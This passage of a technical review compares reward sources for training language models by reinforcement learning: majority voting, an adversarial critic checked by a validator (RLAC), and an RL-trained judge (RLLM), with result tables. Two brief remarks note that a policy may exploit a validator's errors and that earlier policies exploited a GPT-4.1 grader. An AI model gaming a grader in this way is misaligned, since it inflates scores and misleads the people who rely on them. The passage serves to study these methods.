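Voting over more attempts helps only when the policy gives the right answer more often than any wrong one. Suppose it gives the right answer 55% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. The right answer wins a vote of 9 attempts 62% of the time and a vote of 65 attempts 79% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the wrong answer wins 62% of the time with 9 attempts and 79% of the time with 65.

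Training then makes the winning answer more common. If five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and three give the right one, each wrong attempt gets an advantage of +0.77 and each right one gets −1.29. The right answer becomes rarer and is less likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote each round. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the reward is reliable only while the right answer has the majority.

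The policy's attempts at each question can end up all giving the same answer. Every attempt then earns a reward of 1, training stops, and the rewards don't show which answers are wrong. The second of these papers proposes tracking the leading answer's share of the vote and how often the leading answer changes, neither of which requires an answer key. A change can reveal that a question is contested, but a wrong answer that has led from the start will look the same as a right one.

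Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters but not essays, which will all be worded differently.

An outside check can break the cycle. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks answers with a tool, so the most common answer can lose its lead if it is wrong. JURY-RL, described earlier, uses Lean for a similar purpose.

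### Training a critic alongside the policy

Some outputs have too many possible faults to check them all. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and a program may fail on any of countless inputs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a second model, the critic, to find the fault that an attempt is most likely to have. For biographies, training works like this:

1. The policy writes several biographies of the same person.
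2. The critic picks out one claim in each that it expects to be wrong.
3. A validator, which for this task is a program that consults Wikipedia, checks the claim.
4. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns a reward and the policy doesn't. If it is right, the policy earns the reward.
5. Both models train on these results.

An output is free of faults if it passes even the hardest check, so the policy $\pi$ should do as well as possible against the best critic $\kappa$:

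$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y, c)\right]$$

Here the policy writes output $y$ for prompt $x$, the critic chooses the check $c$, and $R$ is 1 if the output passes and 0 otherwise. The formula describes an ideal critic that always finds any fault in the output. A real critic can miss faults, and the policy is then rewarded for a faulty output.

The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model.

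| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Fact checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| General reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic (RLAC) | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

Training with the critic worked slightly better than checking every fact, and it needed less than a fifth as many checks. The validator that checked facts during training also produced the final scores, so if the model learned to exploit the validator's mistakes, that would raise its scores too. In programming, where the critic proposed test inputs, the method narrowly beat training on a fixed set of tests, using 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000 and about 192,000 test runs instead of 7.9 million.

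The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze it, a smaller policy scored 0.825 by writing less, slightly above the 0.817 it scored with a critic that adapted. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, down from 19.6 before training, while training with the adapting critic raised the average to 21.6. In programming, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in a few rounds, while an adapting critic's share stayed above 39%.

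This approach applies the idea that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. It works only for faults that a validator can confirm. If a critic reports that an essay is dull, for example, the validator can't check that claim against Wikipedia.

### Training a judge by reinforcement learning

*RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues) trains the judge first and the policy afterwards. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy answered hard mathematics problems, and a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled each answer right or wrong. The 32-billion-parameter judge then learned by reinforcement learning, earning a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label. It wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and saw no reference answer.

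Training raised the judge's accuracy on new answers from 70% to 81%. The policy then trained on the judge's verdicts, again without reference answers. The table gives the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions.

| Source of the reward | Average after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 35.2 |
| Best of three reward models that don't write out reasoning | 36.1 |
| The 1.7-billion-parameter model itself as judge | 38.8 |
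| gpt-oss-120b as judge | 41.3 |
| 32-billion-parameter judge, untrained | 41.9 |
| 32-billion-parameter judge, trained | 43.4 |

The trained judge produced a better policy than the larger model that had labelled the judge's training data. This may be because labelling was easier than judging. Whitehouse and colleagues used a language model for the labels because rules could not easily check the final answers, which suggests that the labelling model had reference answers to compare them with.

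To improve the policy further, the judge had to be trained on that policy's own answers. Judges trained on answers from a weaker or stronger model also became more accurate on answers of that kind, but training with them didn't improve the policy further. A trained judge given reference answers reached 92% accuracy, but the resulting policy scored 43.2, no better than the policy whose judge had no reference answers.

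The method failed when the judge was as small as the policy. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge was still 57% accurate after training on the labels, and the policy trained with it scored 37.8, slightly worse than the policy trained with the untrained judge. The labels contained useful information, but the small judge couldn't learn from them.

For general requests, an untrained judge compared pairs of answers. When the small model acted as its own judge, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 39.2% to 49.2%. This is weaker evidence than the mathematics scores because language models graded the test. Another benchmark, Arena-Hard, uses the same GPT-4.1 grader that Liu and colleagues' policies learned to exploit.

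### What each method gets from outside the policy

Several of these projects removed or weakened their source of outside information, which gives some idea of how much each method depends on it.

| Method | What comes from outside | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | Criteria that a stronger model writes from reference answers | Without reference answers, the HealthBench score falls from 35.9% to 32.0% (Gunjal and colleagues) |
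| Probability of the reference | A short answer to every question | The method has nothing to reward |
| Majority vote | Nothing | – |
| Adapting critic | Checks by a validator | With random verdicts, the share of correct facts is 0.607, below the untrained 0.619 (Wu and colleagues) |
| Trained judge | A larger model's labels | An untrained judge leaves the policy 1.5 points lower (Whitehouse and colleagues) |

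Rubrics written without reference answers keep much of their value, because they still contain what the stronger model knows. In the same experiment, training with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer produced a policy that scored 23.9%. Giving the judge the reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without reference answers instead raised the score about as much. Human-written rubrics led to 34.8%, slightly less than model-written rubrics based on reference answers. For these medical questions, the information in a rubric seems to matter more than whether a person wrote it.

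A policy can improve without outside information, as the majority vote and the small model judging itself show. Both methods use extra computation to bring out what the model can already do. The vote combines many attempts, and the small judge reasoned at length about answers that the policy had written without long reasoning. Neither method can be relied on to correct a mistake that the model makes consistently, because that mistake can win the vote or convince the judge.

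Outside information can help even if it isn't available at every step. Occasional checks by a perfect verifier repaired some of the flawed rewards in the arithmetic experiments, and experts can add missing criteria to a rubric between rounds of training. The second method works for medical advice, where an expert can recognise a dangerous dose, but not for business plans, where the rubric's author can only guess which criteria lead to profit.
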